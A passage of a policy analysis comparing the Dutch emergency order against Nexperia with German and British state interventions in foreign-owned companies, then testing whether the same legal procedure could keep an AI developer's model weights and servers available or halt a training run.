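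Russia retaliated on 11 May by banning dealings with the company, which lost its Russian gas supply. It had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices to honour its contracts, and needed a state loan of up to €10 billion. In November the German government cut the company's capital to zero and took all the new shares. The former owner could at most claim what its shares had been worth, presumably very little by then. EU state-aid conditions require Germany to sell most of the company, now called SEFE, by the end of 2028.

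Rosneft's German companies held stakes in three refineries and accounted for about 12% of Germany's refining capacity. After the EU adopted an embargo on Russian oil in June 2022, banks and suppliers became reluctant to deal with the companies. On 16 September the ministry made the Bundesnetzagentur their trustee under the amended Energy Security Act.

Rosneft sued and lost in March 2023, when the Federal Administrative Court held that the danger to fuel supplies was real and the trusteeship proportionate. The court also accepted the ministry's decision not to hear Rosneft beforehand, because the company might have moved money out. A Dutch court might well have accepted Karremans's secrecy for the same reason, but nobody is known to have asked one to rule on it.

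Each trusteeship order lasts six months at most, so the ministry kept renewing the trusteeship. At the end of 2025, Rosneft still owned the companies but could not run them.

### Britain's one-day law

Jingye bought British Steel in 2020. British Steel's two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe were the last in Britain that made steel from iron ore. On 27 March 2025 the company began consulting its workers about closing them, saying it was losing about £700,000 a day. The British government offered money and then offered to buy the raw materials itself, but the talks failed and Jingye stopped ordering enough raw materials. A blast furnace that cools down is very hard to restart, so the furnaces might have closed permanently within weeks.

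The British government recalled parliament on Saturday 12 April, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The Act lets a minister order a steel company to keep particular equipment running. If the company disobeys, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and run the equipment themselves. Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse risks up to two years in prison.

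The British law resembles the Goods Availability Act more than the German laws do. Like the Dutch act, it covers equipment, leaves ownership of the shares unchanged and relies on criminal penalties, and its maximum prison term is the same as in the Dutch text of 1952. But British MPs could read the powers before they voted for them, whereas the Dutch parliament learned of the order two weeks after Karremans issued it.

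The British government also had to put money into British Steel, more than £200 million by the autumn of 2025, largely for raw materials and wages. Jingye still owned the company at the end of that year and was negotiating with the government over its future.

### How unusual the Dutch action was

| | Gazprom Germania | Rosneft's German companies | British Steel | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
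| Legal basis | Foreign Trade and Payments Act, then Energy Security Act | Energy Security Act | Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | Goods Availability Act; company law for the court's measures |
| Trigger | Gazprom's exit, 31 March 2022 | EU oil embargo, 3 June 2022 | Plan to close the furnaces, 27 March 2025 | First reports about Zhang, 18 September 2025 |
| Days from trigger to control | 4 | 105 | 16 | 12 to the order, 19 to the court's ruling after a full hearing |
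| Powers over management | Trustee votes the shares, appoints, dismisses and instructs managers | The same | Minister directs the use of equipment; officials can step in | Minister could block changes; court suspended the chief executive and moved the votes |
| Compensation | At most the value of the lost shares | None for the trusteeship itself; due after expropriation | Minister may set up a scheme | The Act covers damage caused by an order |
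| Response of the owner or its government | Russian ban on dealings; gas deliveries stopped | Lawsuit, dismissed in March 2023 | Talks with the government | Chinese export restriction; appeals, lawsuits and a treaty claim of up to $8 billion |
| Latest known position | State-owned since November 2022 | Still under trusteeship at the end of 2025 | Still owned by Jingye at the end of 2025 | Order expired by 30 September 2026 at the latest; court's measures in force |

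The Dutch government was neither especially fast nor especially harsh. Habeck acted in a third of the time and took far more power. In three of the four cases, a government was reacting to steps the owner or its chief executive had taken to wind a business down or move it elsewhere. In the fourth, the trouble came from sanctions and from other companies' reluctance to deal with Rosneft.

At first, all four companies nominally kept their owners. Leaving ownership in place lets a minister act quickly, without finding a buyer or agreeing a price, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with the owner. Germany ended that conflict at Gazprom Germania by taking the company over. The trusteeship at Rosneft's companies went on for years, and the "temporary" share transfer at Nexperia has lasted more than a year.

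Retaliation depended on what the owner's country could withhold. Gazprom Germania relied on Russian gas and Nexperia on a Chinese packaging plant, and both were cut off within weeks. British Steel could buy iron ore and coking coal on the world market, so China had no comparable way of stopping its furnaces. Russia had less to gain by cutting off oil that Germany had already promised to give up. Karremans told parliament that China's export restriction hadn't been the most likely reaction. But Gazprom Germania should have been a warning, because only three years earlier Russia had punished Germany for taking control of the company by cutting off its gas.

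Nexperia was still delivering normally when the Dutch government intervened, whereas Germany was in the middle of a gas crisis and the British furnaces were close to running out of raw materials. The German and British measures were public from the first day, unlike the Dutch order. Germany and Britain also had to support the companies they controlled. The Dutch order cost the treasury nothing at the outset, because Karremans only forbade changes at a profitable company and left it to the court to put someone else in charge.

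Germany and Britain also eventually adopted laws written for the purpose. The German Energy Security Act now requires a concrete danger that the company will fail to do its job and that energy supplies will suffer. A company can rely on these conditions in court, as Rosneft did. The Goods Availability Act still requires only that a minister judge an order necessary to prepare for an emergency.

### What kind of precedent it is

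No judge is known to have ruled on whether the Nexperia order was lawful, so the next company to receive such an order could still persuade a court that the Act doesn't allow it.

The case sets a practical precedent because it makes a second order easier to issue. Ministry officials have now drafted an order, appointed supervisors and worked out how to reach foreign factories through a Dutch holding company. A minister also knows roughly how parliament would react. Most of the criticism in the debate of 4 December 2025 concerned timing and diplomacy. Grinwis told the Tweede Kamer that Karremans had been justified in intervening, and even Van der Lee said he didn't mean that the minister should never have used the Act.

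Foreign owners will also have learned from the Nexperia order, which worked partly because nobody at the company expected it. The next order won't be as much of a surprise. An owner who expects one can register patents outside the Dutch company, keep copies of the know-how elsewhere, or make sure that no single country holds an essential step in production, years before a minister has any reason to act. Some of these precautions would be ordinary business, and an official would struggle to tell them from preparations for a transfer.

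Oualhadj asked Karremans how he would keep the order from becoming a precedent, and he replied on 19 December that the Act "is and remains" an exceptional instrument. She also asked which criteria the ministry would apply to other strategically important companies, and whether it would share them with parliament, at least in confidence. He referred her to earlier letters on industrial policy and strategic dependence. Those letters explain which capabilities the government wants to keep, but a company can't tell from them when a minister would issue an order.

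His assurance is believable as a forecast, because the first use of the power caused enough trouble to deter most ministers, but it is much weaker as a limit on that power.

### What parliament asked for

The December debate produced eight motions, which the house took up five days later. Dutch motions don't bind the government, but ministers usually carry them out or explain why not. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia* records the results.

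| Proposer | Request | Minister's advice | Result on 9 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dassen | Work towards shared European tools for stopping the loss of strategic knowledge and capacity | No objection | Adopted |
| Dassen | Study a power to intervene in any company, whatever the year of the investment or takeover | Against | Rejected |
| Grinwis | Work out which further policy tools are needed | No objection, if an overview of existing tools was enough | Adopted |
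| Oualhadj | Press for a faster European plan for chip production, especially legacy chips | No objection | Adopted |
| Dekker | Study extending the Vifo Act to other sectors, and strategic state shareholdings | No objection | Adopted |
| Van Lanschot | Map the most important private economic infrastructure, perhaps as a "top 100" | No objection, if the results could stay confidential | Adopted |
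| Van der Lee | Report on economic security every six months | No objection, if security services gave confidential briefings where necessary | Adopted |
| Van der Lee | Set up an outside advisory committee on economic security | Against | Held over at his request |

The rejected motion was the most relevant to Nexperia. Wingtech had bought its majority too early for the Vifo Act to cover the purchase, and Dassen wanted the government to look for a way to deal with such cases. Karremans answered that parliament had deliberately limited how far back the Vifo Act reaches, to protect legal certainty and the investment climate. He added that reviewing older deals wouldn't survive a court challenge.

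This is a reasonable argument about screening, but it is hard to reconcile with what he had done. The Vifo Act doesn't cover old acquisitions, so a minister who is worried about one has to use another law, and the Goods Availability Act has no cut-off date. A law on existing owners, with conditions and a right to be heard, could have given investors more certainty than they have now.

None of the eight motions proposed changing the Goods Availability Act itself. Its broad wording is unchanged, and a minister can still use it without asking parliament.

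### The promised evaluation

During the debate, Karremans promised Van Lanschot that he would evaluate the framework for using the Act, consider what the government's other powers lacked, and inform parliament. He did not commit to a date or to making the results public. Two weeks later he wrote that the evaluation should take place once the case had calmed down.

The government doesn't appear to have published the evaluation by early December 2026. The case is still unsettled, with lawsuits pending in two countries. The ministry also has a reason to wait, because Wingtech could use an official admission of mistakes to support its treaty claim. But if the evaluation has to wait until the last lawsuit ends, parliament may not see it for years, and another minister could use the Act in the meantime.

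In a letter of 20 February, *Evaluatie van de Wet ongewenste zeggenschap telecommunicatie* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2026), Karremans presented research evaluating two related laws, the Vifo Act and a similar law for telecoms companies. The researchers concluded that both were probably achieving their aims. They did not assess the Goods Availability Act, so their findings were not the evaluation he had promised.

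### Changes to Dutch law

The clearest change so far is to the Vifo Act, under which the government screens new investments. Dutch IT Channel's *Kabinet beschermt zes nieuwe tech-sectoren* reports that it will cover six more fields from 1 January 2027:

- artificial intelligence
- biotechnology
- advanced materials
- nanotechnology
- sensor and navigation technology
- nuclear technology for medical use

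Karremans's successor, Heleen Herbert, sent the draft decree to both houses of parliament in June 2026. It was then to go to the Council of State for advice. According to Taylor Wessing, the extension concerns specific AI technologies, so it may not cover every company that builds or uses AI.

Nexperia was at most part of the reason for the extension. In a letter of 24 April, *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026), the cabinet described the extension as carrying out Dekker's motion. But Karremans had told parliament before the vote that he already intended to extend the law. The extension also wouldn't have helped with Nexperia, since the Vifo Act already covered semiconductors.

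The cabinet did less with the other half of Dekker's motion. It wrote that the state should be cautious about buying strategic shareholdings directly, because they are expensive and can distort markets. The state already has an emergency fund that lets it immediately take a temporary stake in a strategic company. That fund is for cases where a planned investment by a foreign state, or by someone acting on its instructions, threatens national security, whereas Nexperia's investor had been in place for years.

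For Van Lanschot's list of important companies, the cabinet pointed to a bill on the resilience of critical organisations, which the lower house passed on 15 April 2026. Once it is in force, ministers will designate critical organisations, which will have to assess their own risks and protect themselves. This could help the government spot problems earlier, and Dassen's main complaint about Nexperia was that it had not done so. But it would help only if the government designated companies like Nexperia, and parliament is to hear about the designations in confidence.

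Van der Lee wanted the government to be stricter. In Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), the record of a meeting on 4 March, he pointed out that the Vifo Act had led to only one prohibition, and put the French figure at more than 90 in recent years. He had reason to ask whether the ministry was using the ordinary law enough to avoid needing the emergency one, though a small number of prohibitions doesn't prove that a screening law is weak, because risky buyers may stay away or accept conditions.

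Larger amendments to the Vifo Act will have to wait because the ministry is giving priority to putting revised EU screening rules into Dutch law, which it expects to take about two years. Negotiations on those rules began in 2024, before the order to Nexperia.

### Europe's part

Karremans told parliament in December 2025 that the EU had no instrument he could have used at Nexperia. Some member states screen investments beforehand and others can intervene afterwards, but these powers are national. Parliament passed a motion by Dassen asking the government to work towards shared European powers. A European procedure would spread the political risk and make it harder for China to single out one country, but it would also involve many more people in a decision that Karremans had kept from nearly everyone.

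Dutch officials tied the case most directly to the planned revision of the EU's Chips Act, a programme for expanding chip production. In her motion, Oualhadj cited the disruption to chip supplies and argued that more European capacity would reduce the pressure on national emergency laws such as the Goods Availability Act. Karremans promised to include her request in the Dutch negotiating position. He also wanted to stimulate European demand for advanced chips, since new factories need customers.

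This would address the cause of the problem better than another power to issue orders. If Europe had several large packaging plants, China couldn't have stopped so many deliveries, and a minister would have had less reason to fear the loss of one company. But Oualhadj pointed out that the new Chips Act wouldn't apply until 2028, and factories take years to build after that. Customers would also have to pay more for European chips than for Chinese ones, which they have mostly declined to do.

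### Whether the case deters investors

Oualhadj worried that the order would frighten foreign investors away from strategic sectors. An investor can plan for a screening law because it learns whether the government objects before it pays. Wingtech invested lawfully and lost control of Nexperia about six years later, partly through a law no minister had used before, so even investors with no sympathy for Wingtech may wonder whether the same could happen to them. Wingtech still maintains that the Dutch measures violate its rights as a shareholder, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026).

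Karremans told parliament he had given his interview to the *Guardian* because foreign media were creating the impression that the Netherlands could simply take companies away. He argued that the opposite was true, and that companies often choose the country because of its strong rule of law and the Enterprise Chamber. He also thought that doing nothing would have hurt the investment climate, since carmakers and electronics companies don't want to depend on a single country for their chips.

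His point about the Enterprise Chamber is stronger than it may sound. Wingtech lost its votes in a procedure that also applies to Dutch owners, after a chief executive placed a $200 million order with his own company. A minority investor might well be reassured that a court can stop such dealings within days. His argument about dependence is weaker, because a carmaker worried about a chip shortage can buy from Infineon without avoiding the Netherlands.

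The deterrent effect is therefore probably real but narrow. A Chinese company that wants to buy a European manufacturer with valuable know-how has good reason to offer less or look elsewhere, while a Canadian pension fund buying a Dutch software company has little reason to worry. Some officials may intend this deterrence. The evaluation of the Dutch telecoms law counted it as a success that risky investors stayed away, because the government then didn't have to intervene.

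Investment figures are unlikely to show whether the order deterred investors. Chinese investment in Europe was far below its 2016 peak before the order, and the new screening rules will affect it too. The search for investors in Nexperia, which Evertiq reported in November 2026, will be better evidence about the company than about the Netherlands as a place to invest. A buyer would have to consider the Chinese court's asset freeze, the missing factories and an owner who objects to the sale, so a low offer wouldn't prove that Dutch politics had deterred investors.

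The government could easily reduce the uncertainty by publishing the criteria Oualhadj asked for. For example, it could say that it will consider an order only if someone is about to move essential production or knowledge out of Europe, and that it will review the order every few months. Karremans could have stated both conditions without revealing anything about Zhang or the ministry's sources. They would slightly limit a future minister's discretion, which is probably why ministers prefer to call the Act exceptional without setting criteria.

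## Applying the Nexperia procedure to an AI developer

No Dutch official appears to have said publicly whether a minister could use the Goods Availability Act on a company that develops AI. In the December debate in the Tweede Kamer, Oualhadj mentioned AI only as something that Dutch work on chips would help advance. A Taylor Wessing article on Nexperia noted that the government planned to extend the Vifo Act to some AI technologies, but that law screens investors. Any view on whether the rest of the procedure would work on an AI developer is therefore an inference from the Dutch laws and what happened at Nexperia.

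A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Training a leading model uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Afterwards, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough servers can run the model.

### Keeping a model or stopping a training run

Karremans wanted Nexperia to keep producing. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025) describes the danger as critical technology and production capacity becoming unavailable.

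A government could want the same from an AI developer. If Dutch hospitals relied on a model to read scans and its owner planned to withdraw it, a minister might order the company to keep the model and the servers it runs on. But if a government feared that a model still in training would help people make biological weapons, or would escape its developer's control, it would want the company to stop training it.

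According to the government's memorandum on the 2004 amendments, a Tweede Kamer document, the Act allows conserving measures in preparation for crises, by which the government meant situations of scarcity, and is not an emergency law. Stopping the training of a dangerous model would not address a scarcity, and Dutch administrative law forbids a minister to use a power for a purpose other than the one parliament gave it for. A developer could therefore challenge an order to stop training, but the order would stay in force unless a judge agreed to suspend it, so even a legally weak order might interrupt a training run for several days.

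The wording of article 2 produces odd results if an order arrives while a developer is training a model. If the minister forbids any change in how the company uses its servers, it has to continue training, because that is what it is using them for. But it has to stop if he forbids any change to the model's weights, since every step of training changes them.

The minister could avoid this confusion by ordering a particular change in how somebody uses a good, such as switching a server to other work. This power is the best textual basis for stopping a training run, but the change must still serve to keep goods available. The minister might argue that hospitals would need the servers after a cyberattack, so the developer should keep them free. That would be a legitimate reason if he believed it, but not if it was a pretext for stopping the training.

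The ban on consuming or processing goods is less useful. Running a model doesn't use up its weights, and it wears out the chips only slowly. In the 1952 law, the Dutch word for processing, *verwerken*, appears next to "consume" and most naturally refers to materials, though it is also the usual word for processing data.

A training run consumes a great deal of electricity. According to the 2004 memorandum, courts had accepted electricity as a good in criminal law, but doubt remained in private and public law. Parliament therefore wrote electricity into the Distribution Act. The same law amended the Goods Availability Act without adding electricity to it, and a developer's lawyer would certainly point out the omission. Even if electricity counts as a good under that Act, reducing a training run's consumption does little to keep electricity available for an emergency months later.

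### Whether weights and servers are goods

Goods are tangible things and property rights, under the Civil Code as printed in the Staatsblad's *Boeken 3, 5, 6 en 7 van het Burgerlijk Wetboek* (1991). For an AI developer's main assets, this probably means the following:

| Asset | Is it a good? | What an order could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and data centre buildings | Yes, they are things | Moving, dismantling or altering them |
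| Contract to rent servers | Probably, as a property right | Ending or changing the contract |
| Patents and copyright in software | Yes, as property rights | Changing them, though perhaps not selling them |
| Disk that holds the weights | Yes, it is a thing | Moving or erasing the disk |
| The weights themselves | Doubtful | Changing or deleting them, if they count |
| What the engineers know | No | Nothing |

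Model weights are hard to classify because they are information, not tangible objects. They qualify as goods under the Act only if a property right covers them. Copyright protects the creative choices of a human author, but no person chooses the individual values of the weights. A company can protect weights as a trade secret, but it is doubtful whether that makes them goods, as it is for Nexperia's know-how.

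The problem is much older than AI. Van der Steur's doctoral thesis, *Grenzen van rechtsobjecten* (2003), lists software and information among the borderline cases of Dutch property law, along with electricity and goodwill. She explains that without an object that someone can own or that an intellectual property right can cover, there is no good, and so nothing to transfer, pledge or seize. By her criteria, electricity is a thing but goodwill is not.

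Dutch courts have been fairly flexible in applying existing law to digital objects. In 2012 the Supreme Court applied the rules on sales to standard software. That year it also upheld a conviction for stealing a virtual mask and amulet in the online game RuneScape. But the victim lost the objects when the thief took them, whereas a developer still has its weights after someone copies them.

Karremans counted know-how among the means of production his order protected. If that was right, model weights should qualify too, since a file of numbers is much easier to identify than what an engineer knows. The lawmakers of 1952 also wanted the Act to cover intangible things. No court has ruled on either argument, so a careful minister would mention the weights in the order but rely on the servers, the disks and the rental contract.

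That would give the minister a fairly solid ban on deleting the weights, because deletion changes the disk, but a weaker ban on copying them. Copying leaves the disk in the same place and condition, so he would have to argue that reading it for this purpose is a new way of using it.

### Other powers for stopping a run

The Distribution Act offers an indirect way to stop training. According to the 2004 memorandum, officials realised before 2000 that no law let them order programmers to repair systems that couldn't handle the new date. Parliament therefore added a power to make companies perform services. A minister could use this power to order a data centre to give its computing capacity to the state. The developer and the data centre's other customers would have to wait, and the data centre could plead force majeure if they complained.

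The government attached no penalty to ignoring such an instruction because it reasoned that a supplier who receives the usual price has little reason to refuse. That is probably true of a company that rents out servers, but not of a developer that owns its servers and wants to finish a training run. If such a developer refused, officials would have to carry out the instruction themselves at the company's expense, which the law allows.

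The power also requires extraordinary circumstances, a public decree and a bill in parliament. According to the memorandum, the government can rely on unwritten emergency law if there is no time for a decree. The memorandum gives the example of the 1995 floods in Limburg, when the authorities made clear that officials could use requisition powers before the decree was ready. The government can rely on unwritten emergency law only if a vital interest, such as public safety, is under threat and the ordinary powers are insufficient.

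A government that believed a training run endangered the public would have a stronger case here than under the Goods Availability Act, because it could give its real reason. It would also have to defend that reason in parliament, possibly with test results that experts dispute.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is the obvious power to use against a dangerous model already on the European market, but it is a poor fit for one still in training.

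### How long it takes to copy a model

If a model has a trillion parameters (individual weights) and each takes up two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about 27 minutes.

The Dutch ministry took twelve days to go from the first warning to the order, which is enough time to copy the model almost 650 times over the same line.

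| What someone copies | Size | Speed of the line | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| Weights compressed to half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 10 gigabits a second | 7 minutes |
| Weights and the data needed to resume training | About 14 terabytes | 10 gigabits a second | Just over 3 hours |
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |

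These are ideal speeds, but a line running at a tenth of its capacity would still finish the first copy in under five hours. To make one copy take twelve days, a developer would have to limit its outgoing traffic to about 15 megabits a second, slower than many home connections. Such limits are possible if the weights are on a separate network. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in 2025 that it had begun to restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit could give a minister who learns of a plan to copy a model several more days, but only if the company had put it in place before the minister was warned.

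How much the 27 minutes matter depends on what the government wants. If it wants to keep a model available in Europe, a copy in California does no immediate harm, because the original is still in place. The danger is that someone deletes the original or the keys that decrypt it, which can take seconds. A second copy held by a trusted party would solve most of that problem.

If the government wants to stop a training run, copying is more dangerous, because the developer can resume the run somewhere else. But someone with all 14 terabytes can't continue at anything like the same pace without thousands of suitable chips, and that many chips are expensive and easy to notice. A finished model is much harder to contain, because running it takes only a handful of servers.

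Nexperia had a milder version of the same problem, because its know-how was much easier to move than its factories. The order was useful against the slow part of Zhang's plan, and a similar order would be most useful for controlling the slow parts of an AI developer's business, its data centres and chip supply.

### A developer with a Dutch head office

Merwede is an invented company that employs 300 people in Utrecht and belongs to an American parent. It rents 20,000 chips in a Finnish data centre, where it is training a model with a trillion parameters. Dutch hospitals already use an earlier version. On a Monday, a security engineer warns the ministry that the chief executive plans, that Friday, to copy the weights to a company he owns in the United States, erase the originals and cancel the Finnish contract.

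Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, already has a similar arrangement. Its head office is in Amsterdam, and it runs a large data centre in Finland.

Officials would probably know Merwede less well than they knew Nexperia after two years of talks. AI developers routinely copy weights between data centres to serve customers, so a copy sent to America might look normal. The ministry would also be lucky to get four days' warning. If the engineer had only noticed the transfer in the records afterwards, the copy would already have been in America.

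The Act fits reasonably well because the minister wants to keep something available. He would have to describe an emergency, such as hospitals losing a system they depend on. In his answers to Oualhadj, Karremans said the government considers a dependency risky and strategic if a product, service or technology is crucial to public interests and its supply is likely to be interrupted. Merwede's model might meet that test in a hospital that has no alternative ready. But Van der Lee's point that other companies make similar chips would be a stronger objection if applied to AI models, since a customer can often switch models much faster than a carmaker can approve another transistor.

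The minister has until Friday, so he can't spend a week collecting evidence and several more days consulting colleagues. The 1952 text in the Staatsblad allows some haste by letting a minister authorise other people to issue orders in his name. They normally need written authorisation, but in urgent cases it is enough for the minister to have announced their appointment in the gazette or on the radio. If these rules still apply, an official on night duty could issue the order. It would be harder to find an official who understands the evidence well enough to take that responsibility.

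**Order.** The minister could order Merwede to:

- keep the weights, the training data and the disks that hold them intact;
- continue the rental contract in Finland;
- ask permission before copying the weights to any new location.

This order might be easier to carry out than the one at Nexperia. Nexperia's Dutch head office had to work through subsidiaries to reach factories abroad, while Merwede's engineers control the Finnish servers directly from Utrecht. If the chief executive ignored the order, officials could make the company's staff help prevent the breach. One engineer with the right access could block the chief executive's account and the outgoing traffic within minutes.

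That depends on who has access. If the chief executive has the only keys to the encrypted weights, the engineer can stop him from copying them but can't keep them usable. The Finnish data centre could disconnect the servers from the network, but it isn't a Dutch company, so the minister would need Finland's help. Germany could have stopped Nexperia's machines at the border, but data leaving a Finnish data centre wouldn't pass through customs.

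**Replacing the management.** Merwede is a Dutch company, so its other directors could ask the Enterprise Chamber to suspend the chief executive and transfer the owner's voting rights, as Nexperia's directors did. The chief executive's plan to transfer the weights to his own company would be an obvious conflict of interest. The court-appointed officials would then have to quickly secure the passwords, encryption keys and server accounts, which would matter as much as the company seals and bank accounts that their counterparts at Nexperia failed to control in Dongguan.

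The officials would also have to keep the staff. When the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days. Neither the Act nor the Enterprise Chamber can force engineers to stay. If Merwede's researchers followed their chief executive, the officials would have a working model but few people able to improve it. At Nexperia, by contrast, the European managers had asked for Zhang's removal, and the wafer plants kept running without him.

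The American parent could retaliate by cutting off Merwede's money and software, and the American government could restrict Merwede's access to chips. Merwede rents its chips from a Finnish owner, which would also come under pressure and might decide to stop renting to it.

The minister could lift the order once an independent custodian had a tested copy of the weights and Merwede had secured enough servers to run them. The state or the hospitals would still need the right to use the model. Lifting the order would be easier than at Nexperia because weights, unlike a wafer plant, can be copied.

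Most of these steps would be harder if the engineer had instead warned that the new model was dangerous and the minister wanted to stop its training. The Goods Availability Act would be the wrong law. The Enterprise Chamber might not help either, because it protects the company's interest, and a risky model can be very profitable. The minister would have to persuade the directors to stop, ask Finland to act, or use the much more drastic emergency powers.

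Stopping the training would also cost more than keeping the model. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, Merwede pays $960,000 a day for its 20,000 chips. If a stop lasted as long as the Nexperia order was in force, about fifty days, the rent alone would be $48 million. If the minister had used the Goods Availability Act after all, Merwede could claim compensation. Under the 1952 text, the minister and the company first try to agree on the amount, and if they fail, a special commission makes the final decision. Merwede would presumably also seek compensation for the lead it had lost to competitors.

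Suspending the order could also do more harm than it did at Nexperia. The Dutch government called that suspension a constructive step in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), but it changed little because the court's measures remained. If the minister suspended an order against Merwede's training run as a diplomatic gesture, the company could resume training from its last saved version the same day. The minister would first need someone to establish that the model was safe enough, and his investment screeners aren't trained to do that.

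### An American developer with a Dutch sales office

The second invented company develops its models in California and trains them in Texas. Its Dutch subsidiary is an Amsterdam office of forty people who sell subscriptions. The American head office makes every important decision.

This is much closer to how the industry is organised. OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices in San Francisco, and Google's is nearby. The leading Chinese developers have theirs in China. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, is in Paris. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google's American parent company owns it and controls the data centres it uses. The United States has most of the world's computing power for AI, and China is a distant second.

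A Dutch ministry would probably learn of a problem at the American company from the press, another government or the company itself. The company's employees in Amsterdam might know no more about the problem than its customers do.

The minister could issue an order to the developer's Dutch subsidiary within hours, but it would protect little beyond laptops, office furniture and customer contracts. The subsidiary's directors would risk prosecution if they disobeyed, yet they couldn't stop a training run in Texas or prevent their parent company from withdrawing a model. Karremans's order reached Nexperia's subsidiaries through the head office that controlled them, but a subsidiary has no such authority over its parent.

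The Enterprise Chamber would face the same problem. It could suspend the subsidiary's directors and place the subsidiary's shares with an administrator, but the administrator would control only a sales office. The parent could respond by serving Dutch customers from Dublin.

The minister could do more if the developer also ran its models in a Dutch data centre. Google and Microsoft have large ones in the Netherlands. He could then order the data centre's owner to keep particular servers in place and connected. But the weights on them would probably be encrypted, and the developer could delete them remotely from California before anyone at the data centre had read the order. Even if the weights survived, the owner might be unable to run them without the keys, and would have no licence to do so.

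If he wanted to stop the model instead, he could have those servers switched off, assuming he found a suitable law. Dutch users might then have slower service or none, but the training in Texas would continue. European governments acting together could at most keep the model out of a large market. That would cost an American developer a lot of money, so the threat might persuade it to change its plans, but this is ordinary regulation and has little in common with the Nexperia intervention.

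Suspending the order would bring the minister very little in return, because he would be giving back control of a sales office.

### What the owner's government could withhold

China could retaliate over Nexperia because most of the company's chips passed through Dongguan. The United States would have more ways to retaliate in a dispute over an AI developer. American companies design most of the chips that AI developers use, run the largest cloud services in Europe and make many of the best models. Washington already restricts chip exports. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to them.

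There has also been a small example of dependence on American software in The Hague. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States had imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off its services to the court, and exactly what happened is disputed. European officials still had reason to ask what other American software might stop working.

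A cut in AI services would take effect faster than China's restriction did. Carmakers could use their stocks of chips for a few weeks, but customers cannot stockpile the service of a model that runs in someone else's data centre, so a hospital or a software company could lose it at once.

Customers cut off from an AI developer might also recover faster. A customer that uses AI to summarise documents can perhaps switch to another supplier in days, and anyone can keep a copy of a model with published weights. Published Chinese models would be useful in a dispute with Washington, and published American ones in a dispute with Beijing, because a government can withhold the next version but can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Replacing an American cloud service or finding other chips would take much longer.

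Washington would not necessarily react this way. It might welcome a Dutch order that kept a model out of Chinese hands, just as it had wanted less Chinese control over Nexperia. It would react very differently if a Dutch minister tried to keep an American company's model weights in Europe or stop it from training models. The Netherlands could respond by restricting the servicing of ASML's chipmaking machines, which American chip factories depend on. But ASML relies on American parts and customers, so both sides would suffer.

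In a dispute with Washington, the Netherlands would also lack its most useful helper from the Nexperia case, since Washington's deal with Beijing got the company's chips moving again. The Dutch would depend mainly on the European Commission, which could threaten to restrict access to a very large market but would have to keep the member states together while some of them were losing cloud services or chips.

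If the owner were Chinese, China would probably respond by withholding minerals and electronic components again. It could apply this pressure even if the AI developer bought nothing from China, as long as other European companies did. A minister estimating the harm from an order would therefore have to look well beyond the developer's own suppliers. Karremans's ministry seems to have neglected roughly this step.

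### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for the comparison is that the procedure depended very little on Nexperia being a chipmaker. It required a Dutch company with real authority over the business, people in the Netherlands who would rather obey than face prosecution, a court that could change who was in charge, and equipment that was hard to move. An AI developer with its head office in the Netherlands would meet the first three conditions. Its servers would be about as hard to replace as a wafer plant's machines, at least for a large training run.

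A similar order could be useful at an AI developer even though model weights are easy to copy. Nexperia's know-how was almost as easy to copy, and the order was still useful because it made helping Zhang risky. Conspiracies at AI companies also need helpers, such as the engineer who has to approve an unusual transfer.

The comparison with Nexperia is weaker for the emergencies that worry people most. The Nexperia order required production to continue, while a government facing a dangerous model would want work to stop. Dutch law treats these aims differently, and employees have different reasons to cooperate with them. Nexperia's European managers were defending their own factories and jobs when they turned against Zhang. Employees who believe in the model they are training, and who may own shares in the company, have much less reason to help a minister stop the work.

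Geography is an even bigger obstacle. Germany and Britain could supervise Nexperia's wafer plants because the plants were on their territory. No European government can do that for a training run in Texas, and a Dutch order can't give a developer's Dutch subsidiary authority it doesn't already have. This objection would no longer apply if the leading developers moved their head offices and data centres to Europe, but there is little sign that they will.

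The Nexperia procedure looks usable for keeping an AI developer's assets available if its head office is in the Netherlands and most of its computing power is in countries willing to help. It would be worth trying even though the law is uncertain, because a ban on deleting weights would burden the company little and an engineer could carry it out at once. The procedure would be a poor substitute for a law written to stop training runs at such a company. It would achieve almost nothing against a developer with only a sales office in the Netherlands.

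Companies that rent out computing power may matter most, even if they don't develop leading models themselves, because developers need their servers. If such a company has its head office in Amsterdam, a minister could use the least disputed part of the Act to order it to keep its servers in place, since servers are plainly physical things. The minister could not use the same order to choose which models the company's customers train.
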